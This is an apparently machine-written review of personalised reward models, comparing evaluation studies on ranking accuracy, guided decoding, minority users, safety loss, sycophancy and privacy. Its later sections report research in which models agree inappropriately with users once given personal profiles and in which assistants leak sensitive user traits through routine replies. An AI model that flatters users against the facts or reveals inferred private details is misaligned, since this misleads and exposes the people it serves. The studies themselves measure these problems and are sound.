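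An average over users can also hide who benefits. A model that predicts 65% of every user's choices correctly has the same average as one that predicts 80% for half the users and 50% for the rest. Four test pairs per user are too few to identify the individuals whom the second model predicts poorly, but researchers can still compare groups of users defined from the learning pairs, such as people who often side with the minority.

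## Test the text that the personalised model writes

Ranking accuracy measures how well a reward model scores existing replies, but users see only the text that the system writes with the help of those scores. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, by Fady Rezk and colleagues, evaluates both. It covers VPL, LoRe, LoRe-Alt, PReF, PAL, the per-user networks MPU and MPU-Avg, and the personalised policy P-DPO. The baselines are two global reward models, GenARM trained on all users' pairs, the policy on its own, and the policy with some of the user's past choices in its prompt.

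The reward models steer a shared policy through reward-guided decoding. Rezk and colleagues consider this the realistic option for a service with many users, because training a policy for each user costs too much and best-of-N is slow.

### Three measures that can disagree

The study measures policy accuracy as well as ranking accuracy. Policy accuracy uses the scoring rule that steers the generated text. The study also measures how similar a generated text is to what the user wrote for the same task.

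For policy accuracy, the score of a complete reply is the sum of what guided decoding uses at each step:

s(y) = sum over t of [ ln π(token t | earlier text) + λ · r(text up to token t) ]

where λ sets the strength of the guidance. A reward model can rank complete replies correctly and still get this sum wrong. Suppose it scores reply A at 0, 0 and 2 as its three tokens arrive, and reply B at 1, 1 and 1. Ranking accuracy uses only the last score, so A wins by 2 to 1. If the policy finds both replies equally probable, the sum favours B by 3 to 2.

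Policy accuracy is also flawed because it can differ between two reward models that would produce identical text in guided decoding. Training on pairs doesn't determine the overall level of a reward model's scores, so one model's scores may all be higher than another's by a constant. During decoding, the constant raises every candidate token's score equally, so the text stays the same. In the sum above, it is added once per token. With λ = 1, a constant of 0.1 adds 5 to a 50-token reply and 10 to a 100-token one, and this may change which reply scores higher.

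The baselines without a reward model use the average log-probability per token instead of the sum. Only the sum penalises long replies, so a guided method can score below the unguided policy even if the reward model does no harm.

### High ranking accuracy, poor guidance

For Reddit TL;DR, Rezk and colleagues trained on ten users and tested on 31 new ones, each with 100 pairs. They describe the preferences as binary and stylistic. The labels are probably the altered ones from Li and colleagues' summary-length test. Accuracies above 80% would be surprising on the annotators' real choices, where no method in the earlier comparisons scored much above 70%.

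| Method | Ranking accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135M policy | Policy accuracy, 1.7B policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAL | 87.0% | Not available | Not available |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| MPU-Avg | 77.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 50.0% | 55.1% |
| Global reward model | 73.7% | 58.8% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 46.7% | 49.7% |
| Policy on its own | Not applicable | 62.0% | 64.6% |

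LoRe's policy accuracy was nearly as high as its ranking accuracy. MPU's ranking accuracy was only six points below LoRe's, but its policy accuracy was between 50% and 55%. A developer who chose MPU over the global reward model for its better ranking would have got lower policy accuracy. PAL has no policy accuracy because it doesn't support guided decoding.

LoRe's 81% calls for some caution if the users differ only in the length they want. A reward model that added a positive constant to each token's reward for one user and a negative constant for another would rank summaries by length when the rewards were summed, but it wouldn't affect which tokens the policy writes. The study didn't evaluate generated summaries, so it can't rule this out.

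The weak correlation between ranking accuracy and policy accuracy is also uncertain, because only eight methods have both scores. For eight items in random order, Kendall's tau has a standard deviation of 0.29, so the reported values of 0.08 to 0.31 are compatible with either no relationship or a moderate one. The individual failures, such as MPU's, are better evidence than the correlation.

On PRISM, the study used the participants' real choices, with 1,232 training users and 139 new ones:

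| Method | Ranking accuracy, all test pairs | Ranking accuracy, one pair per user | Policy accuracy, 7B policy, one pair per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global reward model | 64.5% | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| PReF | 62.7% | 74.3% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 62.5% | 70.7% | Not available |
| LoRe-Alt | 60.3% | 67.2% | 57.1% |
| VPL | 60.3% | 68.4% | 63.8% |
| LoRe | 56.5% | 66.0% | 57.6% |
| MPU | 49.7% | 52.8% | 58.0% |
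| MPU-Avg | 49.1% | 60.4% | 56.4% |

No personalised method ranked the pairs as well as the global model, and the per-user networks did no better than guessing. This result is fairly reliable because it is based on all the test pairs from the new users.

The policy accuracies are much less reliable. To save computation, Rezk and colleagues measured them on one pair per user, which gives a standard error of about four points. The global model's ranking accuracy was also 13 points higher on these pairs than on the full set. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, so the sample is probably easier than the rest. VPL led the global model only with the two smaller policies, by one or two points, but Rezk and colleagues describe it as having the highest policy accuracy and call this a complete inversion of the ranking.

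### Titles that the users wrote

Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP to test the text that a personalised model writes, using an existing collection of researchers' abstracts and titles. It has 485 training users and 126 new users, with about 49 pairs of preferred and rejected titles each. The rejected titles come from similar papers, because a simple linear classifier could recognise titles written by a language model.

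The researchers then used each method to generate a title for an abstract, and compared it with the user's own title. The table gives the word overlap between the two titles (ROUGE-1) on a scale from 0 to 100. The policies are versions of Qwen2.5.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No personalisation | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Global reward model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
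| LoRe | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| MPU-Avg | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| PReF | 40.9 | 45.3 | 45.0 | 45.8 |
| LoRe-Alt | 35.1 | 38.6 | 39.7 | 41.1 |
| VPL | 31.0 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| Random past choices in the prompt | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Retrieved past choices in the prompt | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

With the 7B policy, eight retrieved examples beat LoRe by about three points, and more examples helped further. With the 0.5B policy, LoRe did better, and the examples lowered the score slightly. A very small model seems unable to use them.

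LoRe's personal weights apparently contributed nothing to the text. LoRe's scores match the global reward model's to within 0.03 points at every size, although their ranking accuracies were 66% and 85%. LoRe's ranking accuracy also varied by eight points between runs, while its ROUGE-1 hardly changed. The rewards probably had little effect on what the policy wrote. For this task, the researchers chose λ using a combination of ROUGE-1, policy accuracy and how probable the text was under a language model, and the last criterion favours weak guidance. The small gain over no personalisation may therefore come from another difference in how the two systems generated text.

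Stronger guidance made the titles worse. A second global model, which averages its scores over all the tokens of a reply, had the highest policy accuracy at every size, between 78% and 79%, but titles written with its guidance scored seven to eleven points lower than those written without guidance. Across methods, none of the ranking measures predicted ROUGE-1, and their correlations with it were all slightly negative.

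The way the pairs were made helps to explain this. A rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often identify it from the subject, without any information about the user. When the policy writes a title, nearly every candidate is about the right paper, so the reward model has to choose between phrasings, which training on the pairs doesn't teach it to do.

Three methods also did badly at spotting the wrong paper. VPL ranked 44% of pairs correctly, PReF 51% and PAL 54%, compared with 85% for the global model. Recognising the subject requires no personal information, so these scores suggest that training failed and are weak evidence about the ideas behind the methods. VPL's ROUGE-1 score also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 15 points.

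P-DPO is missing from the table because the paper reports the same results for it at all four policy sizes, probably from a single model. At 0.5B, its ROUGE-1 was 40.7, close to the score without personalisation.

The advantage of examples in the prompt may not come entirely from the user's taste either. Researchers often write several papers on one subject and reuse the names of their methods, so a retrieved title can supply the right words as well as the right style. Even random examples show the policy what a paper title looks like in this dataset. Giving the policy titles by another researcher in the same field would separate these effects from the user's taste, but the study doesn't test this.

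### Why a reward model can't judge text it has guided

Researchers have often tested guided decoding by using the reward model that guided the text to score whether it improved. Rezk and colleagues repeated this test on Pref-LaMP to see how misleading it is. GenARM's own reward model scored the guided title above the unguided one in 100% of cases with three of the policies and in 99.8% with the fourth. GenARM's ROUGE-1 was half a point higher than the unguided policy's at 0.5B but lower at the three larger sizes.

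The reason is that guidance favours text with a high score, whether or not the score is deserved. If a reward model's scores were pure noise and we used it to pick the best of 16 equally good replies, its pick would outscore a 17th, equally good reply in 16 of 17 cases, or 94%. An independent judge would prefer the pick half the time.

*One Adapts to Any* warns that the problem can be worse for personal reward models, because they learn from little feedback and so make larger mistakes. The win rates on Pref-LaMP don't show whether this is true. LoRe-Alt rated its own text better in 96% to 97% of cases, LoRe in about 74%, MPU in 62% and VPL in around 50%, but a low figure may mean either that the reward model is hard to exploit or only that it had little influence on the text.

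Judging the text with a different model from the one that guided its writing avoids circular evaluation. For example, GPT-4o compared FSPO's replies, and a separately trained reward model scored the replies based on PLUS summaries. But a separate judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the guiding model. Two reward models trained on the same five choices by a user may both favour short replies, when the user was choosing the more accurate ones. Rezk and colleagues add that comparing two texts doesn't show whether the better one is good.

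### Published results that don't carry over

According to Rezk and colleagues, LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce its published results on PRISM. They attribute this to problems in how the dataset was prepared, and cite a report in the project's code repository. This casts further doubt on LoRe's ten-point lead over the global model.

Their own low score for LoRe comes from a different setup than the original experiment. They fine-tuned a 0.5B language model instead of using frozen features from a much larger reward model, as LoRe's developers did. They also left out a term that keeps LoRe-Alt close to a pretrained reward model, because they had none to start from. Still, I'd leave the original figure out of any comparison until somebody reproduces it with corrected data.

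Shenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, say openly that they simulated the judgements for PReF. Rezk and colleagues found 90,450 simulated judgements of only 1,809 comparisons in the data. The released code gets these judgements from GPT-4o-mini. PRISM's real conversations gave about 27,000 training pairs.

With PRISM's real choices, the table that gives PReF its starting values is mostly empty, so those values are poor. Rezk and colleagues also had to change PReF to score single replies instead of pairs, because guided decoding needs a score for each partial text. PReF still ranked the real choices better than any other personalised method in the study. Its published PRISM results come from a denser and tidier dataset than a real service is likely to have, but PReF can work without simulated judges.

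### How far the negative results reach

The policies in the study have up to 7 billion parameters, but the reward models have at most 0.5 billion. This favours putting examples in the prompt, because a larger policy both writes better and makes better use of the examples, while LoRe represents the user with the same small model at every policy size. A 7B reward model would have made the comparison fairer.

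The study also uses only one way of turning scores into text. Most of its reward models were trained on complete replies but here have to score fragments. GenARM avoids that problem and did no better, which Rezk and colleagues take as a sign of a more fundamental problem. However, they trained GenARM on pairs from all users without any user information, so we still don't know whether a personalised version would work.

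Results from Ma and colleagues suggest that neither limit fully explains the result. Their best-of-64 test used much larger reward models and complete replies, but the best general reward model captured only 2% of the possible improvement on paper titles. Fine-tuning one of the general models on the policy's own titles did help, so training data seems to matter more than model size or decoding method.

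SynthesizeMe's written personas show a similar gap. They helped Llama 3.1 8B predict people's recorded choices. But when Ma and colleagues had the same model use personas to pick among 64 explanations of why a product or place suits someone, it gained only 1% to 2% of the possible improvement, which was no better than without a persona.

Title writing is a narrow test of personalisation, because a title has only a dozen or so words and most of them depend on what the paper is about. ROUGE-1 also gives no credit for different wording, even if the researcher would have liked the title just as much. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning, put the main methods in the same order at 7B, with 72.2 for retrieved examples, 70.8 for LoRe and 70.2 for no personalisation. So the advantage of retrieved examples isn't only in exact wording. It may still not extend to advice or conversation,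 where a user's taste can affect the whole reply.

### A benchmark whose rankings do carry over

*Personalized RewardBench* reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. The benchmark pairs a reply that covers the points a user cares about with one that avoids them. Both replies are limited to 100 words, so length is a weak clue to which is which. Five annotators checked the replies, and Gemini rewrote those they found unsatisfactory, 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. When another model paraphrased all the replies, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so the models weren't relying on particular phrases.

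General reward models score well above 50% on these pairs without any information about the user, because many of the points are things most people would want. For example, when a bored PhD student asks whether to tell their supervisor, the better reply suggests an honest conversation with the supervisor, while the other only discusses how to change the research.

Adding the user's past posts to the input made general reward models less accurate. The developers then trained a separate model to predict, from those posts, a list of points the user would want covered. With this shorter list as input, the reward models recovered their accuracy and were often more accurate than they had been without any user history.

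To test whether the benchmark predicts the quality of generated text, they used six general reward models, again without user information. A 0.5B policy wrote 16 replies to each question, and each reward model picked one. In a second experiment, they used each reward model to train the policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A larger language model then judged how well the replies covered the user's points. The table gives averages over three subject areas. The policy scored 0.136 before any selection or training.

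| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Score with best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the text was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For the two parts of the similarly named PersonalRewardBench, it was between 0.03 and 0.14. But these rankings cover only six models, and the correlation between two unrelated rankings of six models has a standard deviation of 0.45. The developers point out that each accuracy comes from about a thousand pairs per subject area, which makes the individual accuracies precise but doesn't make up for having so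 few models to rank.

One model, InternLM2 1.8B, has a large effect on the result because it ranks last for accuracy but second for text quality in both experiments. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. It may rank well for text because it scores long replies higher, and these tend to cover more points. That would help with generated text but not with benchmark pairs whose replies are similar in length.

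The developers also report NDCG scores of 0.92 and 0.93, compared with 0.66 to 0.70 for the older benchmark. NDCG measures how well one ranking matches another and gives most of the weight to the top places. With their formula and six models, any ranking that puts the right model first scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order. The high NDCG therefore shows little more than that the benchmark identified the best model, which a random ranking would do one time in six.

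Several of the PPO results come from training runs that went wrong. The developers trained without a penalty for drifting from the original policy. With Skywork 8B as the reward model, the policy's score rose to 0.36 on lifestyle questions but fell to 0.04 on arts and 0.02 on society, well below where it started. A benchmark of fixed pairs can hardly predict which runs will collapse like this.

### What could reconcile the two studies

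Two studies found similar correlations but interpreted them differently. On PRISM, Rezk and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.25 to 0.43 between ranking accuracy and policy accuracy, and treated them as a failure. *Personalized RewardBench* reports correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the generated text, and treats them as a success. Both sets of figures are compatible with a weak positive relationship.

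The studies differ on generated text, where Pref-LaMP's correlations are slightly negative. The most likely reason is that the pairs match the generation task more closely in one study than in the other. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the replies in a pair differ in whether they cover the user's points, and the judge scores generated text on whether it covers them too. In Pref-LaMP, the pairs mostly test whether a title fits the paper, while ROUGE-1 measures overlap with the user's exact wording.

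The choice of measure can change how useful a reward model appears. In the best-of-16 experiment, InternLM2 7B raised the coverage of users' points from 0.136 to 0.226. Ma and colleagues used the same reward model on questions from the same test set, but measured overlap with the benchmark's reference replies, which Gemini had written. By that measure, its pick from 64 candidates was no better than a single random reply. Their policy was also larger and had some of the user's past questions in its prompt, so it may have left less room for improvement. But a long reply could easily cover more of the user's points and still overlap less with a 100-word reference reply.

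Neither study tests whether a personalised reward model that ranks a user's choices better also leads to text that the user prefers. *Personalized RewardBench* leaves VPL, PAL and SynthesizeMe out of its generation experiments, and Pref-LaMP uses old titles in place of the users' opinions. A developer with access to real users can test this by having the policy write several replies to each user's request, asking the user to pick one, and checking how often the reward model scores that reply highest. Repeating the check with another user's parameters would show how much of the agreement comes from personalisation.

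## Check for unequal quality and lost safety

A personalised model can produce text that users prefer on average and still serve some of them badly or become less safe. Developers should look at results for each user and group, test safety and factual accuracy before and after adaptation, and check how much a mistaken answer changes what the model predicts for a user.

Dong and colleagues did much of this for eight reward models. Besides the usual ones, they tested a model that gets the user's ID as ordinary text in its prompt. The trained models are based on Llama 2 7B. The six P-SOUPS users are simulated, with opposing tastes taken from Jang and colleagues' work. The table gives accuracy with the largest training sets.

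| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | Reddit TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs on which any user disagrees | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% of users oppose the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Untouched reward model | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Three past choices in the prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| Global reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| User's ID in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
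| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| One model per user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| User-embedding reward model | 86% | 88% | 68% |

The user-embedding model beat the global model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and four on TL;DR. The gap grows with the share of pairs on which at least one user disagrees. The 30% measure would rank TL;DR above PersonalLLM for disagreement, because it doesn't count pairs on which only one of eight users disagrees.

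On TL;DR, the majority vote matched each annotator's choices at least 81% of the time, but the global model was right only 64% of the time. Most of the model's errors there don't come from disagreement between annotators, so a better shared model could help more than personalisation.

More data helped only the methods that distinguish between users. On P-SOUPS, the global model's accuracy stayed near 50% at every size, while the user-embedding model's rose from 55% with 1,000 training pairs to 83% with 10,000. With 1,000 pairs, separate models for each user reached 74%. For new PersonalLLM users with 30 pairs each, GPO scored 83% and the global model 74%. Fine-tuning the global model on those 30 pairs lowered its accuracy to 71%.

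### The user whom the average hides

One PersonalLLM user sides with the majority only 33% of the time. Dong and colleagues found that the global model predicted 35% of this user's choices correctly, compared with an average of 77% for the other seven users. The user-embedding model scored 57% for this user and 88% for the others, and separate models scored 71% and 82%. The user-embedding model had the best average, but it was 14 points less accurate than separate models for the minority user.

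GPO did best for this user, at 81%, but fell below 50% for two others. VPL's figures are identical to the global model's for all eight users, which suggests either posterior collapse or a copying error in the table.

Developers also have to decide which groups to report. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compared how people of different ages, ethnicities and political affiliations rank language models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnicity and 1.5 for politics. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that reward models fit the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that steering them with prompts didn't solve this. But people of the same age can have very different tastes, so developers should also group users by how often they side with the minority and by their personal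 values, which affected how well Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method worked.

### Which models lost safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues then fine-tuned a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning. They tested it before and after on RewardBench, a collection of reply pairs in which one reply is clearly better.

| Model | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat | Hard chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
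| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 84% | 96% | 60% |
| Global, P-SOUPS | 70% | 58% | 65% | 49% |
| User's ID in the prompt, P-SOUPS | 70% | 54% | 74% | 39% |
| One per user, P-SOUPS | 82% | 77% | 76% | 58% |
| Global, PersonalLLM | 83% | 75% | 91% | 47% |
| One per user, PersonalLLM | 88% | 83% | 94% | 55% |

On TL;DR, the global model lost five points on safety, and the other two lost nothing.

The paper describes these losses as a "personalization tax" of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, but separate models lost at most ten points on safety and seven on reasoning. The global model, which isn't personalised, lost more than the separate models on every dataset. I think fine-tuning on a narrow set of contradictory pairs is a more likely cause than personalisation. On P-SOUPS, the global model learned nothing useful about users' preferences and still lost 26 points on reasoning.

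The appendix has no such figures for the user-embedding model, VPL or GPO, so their effect on safety is unknown. RewardBench tests only rankings, so a developer still has to run safety tests on the generated text, using many different users' settings.

### Why rare tastes lose out

A user-embedding model can represent unusual tastes, but its shared network is trained on every user's preference pairs. Suppose 85% of users prefer reply A to reply B. At the start of training, the updates favour A by 85 to 15, so the network learns the majority's ranking first. The vector for a user who prefers B then has to reverse that ranking, and it is often learned from only a few pairs.

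*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measures how common a person's taste is by their support rate, the average share of other users who would make the same choices. It then fits a straight line relating users' accuracy to their support rate. A slope of 0.77 means that a user whose support rate is ten points higher gets predictions that are 7.7 points more accurate.

They simulated 100 PersonalLLM users with 20 training pairs each and defined the 15 with the lowest support as the minority. Their second dataset, DSP, has 500 simulated users who each want one of five styles. Three of the styles have only 5% of users each.

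| Model | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | PersonalLLM slope | DSP minority | DSP majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global reward model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 0.77 | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 0.74 | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 0.80 | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| User embedding (P-RLHF) | 70.3% | 89.3% | 0.52 | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on minority pairs | 73.3% | 90.1% | 0.47 | 72.7% | 76.4% |
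| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 0.42 | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On PersonalLLM, VPL and GPO served the minority worse than the global model did.

PAFO aims for a Pareto improvement, which helps at least one group and harms none:

1. Train a personalised reward model on everybody's pairs, with a user vector and some of the user's past choices as input.
2. For each minority group, continue training a copy of this model on that group's pairs. The copies become specialists, and the original serves as the majority's specialist.
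3. Start the final model from one of the minority specialists and train it on everybody's pairs. For each pair, it learns from the recorded choice and from the probability that the right specialist gives to that choice.

The loss in step 3 is

α · (Bradley–Terry loss) + (1 − α) · (cross-entropy between the specialist's probability and the final model's)

The final model doesn't need the user's group as input, but it keeps only part of the specialists' advantage. On PersonalLLM, the minority specialist scored 86.7% for the minority but only 74.5% for the majority. PAFO achieved about 29% of the specialist's gain for the minority without the loss for the majority.

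PAFO does only slightly better than the simpler remedy of counting minority pairs 1.1 to 1.3 times as heavily. For the PersonalLLM minority, it scored 75.0% against 73.3%, a difference of five out of 300 test pairs. The simpler remedy gave nearly two-thirds of PAFO's gain over the user-embedding model, with almost no downside. On DSP, however, it lowered the majority's accuracy by two points, which PAFO avoided. Meta Reward Modeling's emphasis on hard-to-fit users and P-GRPO's normalisation by group have a similar aim.

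PAFO also has to sort the training users into groups. Zhao and colleagues used simulated users, so they could calculate exactly what each one would choose. Real users mostly judge different replies from one another, so a developer would have to estimate support from a model's predictions, and those predictions may be least accurate for the people PAFO is meant to help.

### When some of a user's answers are wrong

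Simulated users in P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM never contradict themselves. Dong and colleagues suggest that real people's consistency is probably no higher than 0.9, where 1 is perfect, and lower when they don't care about the subject or the replies are nearly the same. If each answer had a 10% chance of being a mistake, 41% of users who answered five questions would make at least one.

There is little evidence on how such errors affect personalised models, apart from the tests in which researchers flipped VPL's and SPL's input labels. A developer can flip each of a user's answers in turn, fit the user again, and count how many held-out predictions change. This takes little compute for VPL and LoRe. In the earlier LoRe example, A stays ahead after one of the four unanimous answers is flipped. I expect a separate scorer's predictions to change more, since it can fit even the wrong answer.

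### Whether profiles make models agree with users

Information about a user can also distort answers that shouldn't depend on who is asking. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding an irrelevant profile lowered accuracy on tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge by up to 4.3%. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes models that answer in line with a user's earlier statements instead of the facts.

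*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement with a claim that the model should correct or qualify. It used 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with a particular simulated user. Placing that user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about mathematics and science slightly lowered the rate, so extra text alone doesn't explain the effect. But the messages were written to suit the profiles, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

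In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 American students. They then asked models for advice about ten conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. With a memory profile distilled from a student's conversations, the share of replies that didn't suggest the asker was at fault rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. It didn't change significantly for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. The prompt with the profile also told the model to personalise its reply, which may account for part of the rise.

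More personal information doesn't always mean more agreement. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models randomly chosen personas. When people asked for advice, the personalised replies were warmer and more hedged, but a judge rated them as accepting the user's framing more than the ordinary replies did in only 27% of comparisons. Personas made models more open to the user's opinion in debates, but didn't systematically increase agreement on factual questions. The factual result may be due to the random choice of personas, since a profile that didn't match the user also had little effect in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests.

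All these experiments put the information in the prompt. A reward model fitted to someone who often picks agreeable replies could plausibly learn to reward agreement, but this is untested. *OP-Bench* (2026) suggests testing whether the model accepts a user's false facts, confirms memories it doesn't have, or endorses exaggerated value claims.

### What codes and profiles reveal

An assistant that writes to other people can give away private information without stating it. A request for low-salt food, for example, can suggest high blood pressure. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants memories that pointed to a health condition, a religion or money problems, and had them answer routine messages about hotels, travel and meals, none of which required this information. Another language model then read each reply and guessed the sensitive information.

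| Assistant | Inferred, ordinary prompt | Inferred, privacy prompt | Stated outright, privacy prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 40.8% | 25.2% | 0.0% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 26.1% | 16.2% | 0.9% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 19.4% | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 55.7% | 27.4% | 2.9% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 61.3% | 37.4% | 14.7% |

The "inferred" figures count a secret as leaked if it was among the top three guesses for any of five replies, so the rate for a single reply is lower. Huang and colleagues subtracted the rate of correct guesses for assistants without the sensitive memories. The privacy prompt barely affected how well the assistants completed their tasks.

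Storing a vector instead of text doesn't guarantee privacy. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that outsiders can infer hidden user information from an assistant's visible choices. A vector may also reveal information about the user to anyone who obtains it. Xu and colleagues' user variable helped predict people's survey answers on subjects including religion and politics. A code learned from choices between replies might reveal as much, but this is still conjecture. A developer could test it by training a classifier to predict traits such as religion or political views from the codes of consenting users.

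### Remedies and what they cost

**Fixed limits.** Gârbacea argues for personalisation within safety constraints that apply to everyone, but doesn't test this experimentally. A strict design removes unsafe replies first and lets the user's weights rank only the rest. Subtracting a safety penalty from the user's reward is weaker, because a high reward can outweigh the penalty. If a harmful reply scores 6 with the user's reward model and a safe one scores 2, a penalty of 3 still leaves the harmful reply ahead. The safety model should stay frozen so that users' preference pairs can't change it. The strict design adds a check to every reply and will sometimes block harmless ones.

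**Falling back on the global model.** When a user has made n choices, a system can use

(1 − λ) · global score + λ · personal score, where λ = n / (n + k)

With k = 20, the personal score gets a weight of 0.2 after five choices and 0.75 after 60. The developer can tune k on held-out users, after putting both scores on the same scale. People with rare tastes are served worst, because the combined score relies mostly on the global model when they have made few choices. For Dong and colleagues' minority user, the global model was less accurate than chance.

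A user's first few choices can identify many such users. Suppose the global model predicts choices correctly 35% of the time for one user in eight and 75% of the time for the rest. If it predicts at most one of a new user's first five choices correctly, there is an 80% chance that the user is in the minority. The system should then ask more questions or rely on the personal score sooner.

**Profiles that users can read and correct.** Jain and colleagues suggest showing users their memory profile and which details influenced a reply, and letting them reduce personalisation. They didn't test these features. Any written profile also loses detail and can contain statements too vague to correct. With LoRe or VPL, a service can show users their recorded choices, let them delete mistakes, and then recompute their weights (LoRe) or latent code (VPL).

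Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving the profile out when a task calls for factual correction. The system then has to recognise such tasks, and if it misclassifies one, it either gives an unpersonalised reply unnecessarily or uses the profile where it could do harm.

**Keeping data private.** *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a method that keeps the profile on the user's device, where a local model adjusts text written by a larger model on a server. The server could infer every personal attribute tested when given the full profile, but only 55% when given the query alone. The method added little to that 55%, but it requires running a second model on the device.

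*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) adds calibrated randomness to DPO training and reports results close to those of ordinary DPO. Its privacy guarantee covers each preference pair rather than everything one person contributed, so it is weaker for people who supply many pairs, and personalisation depends most on those people.
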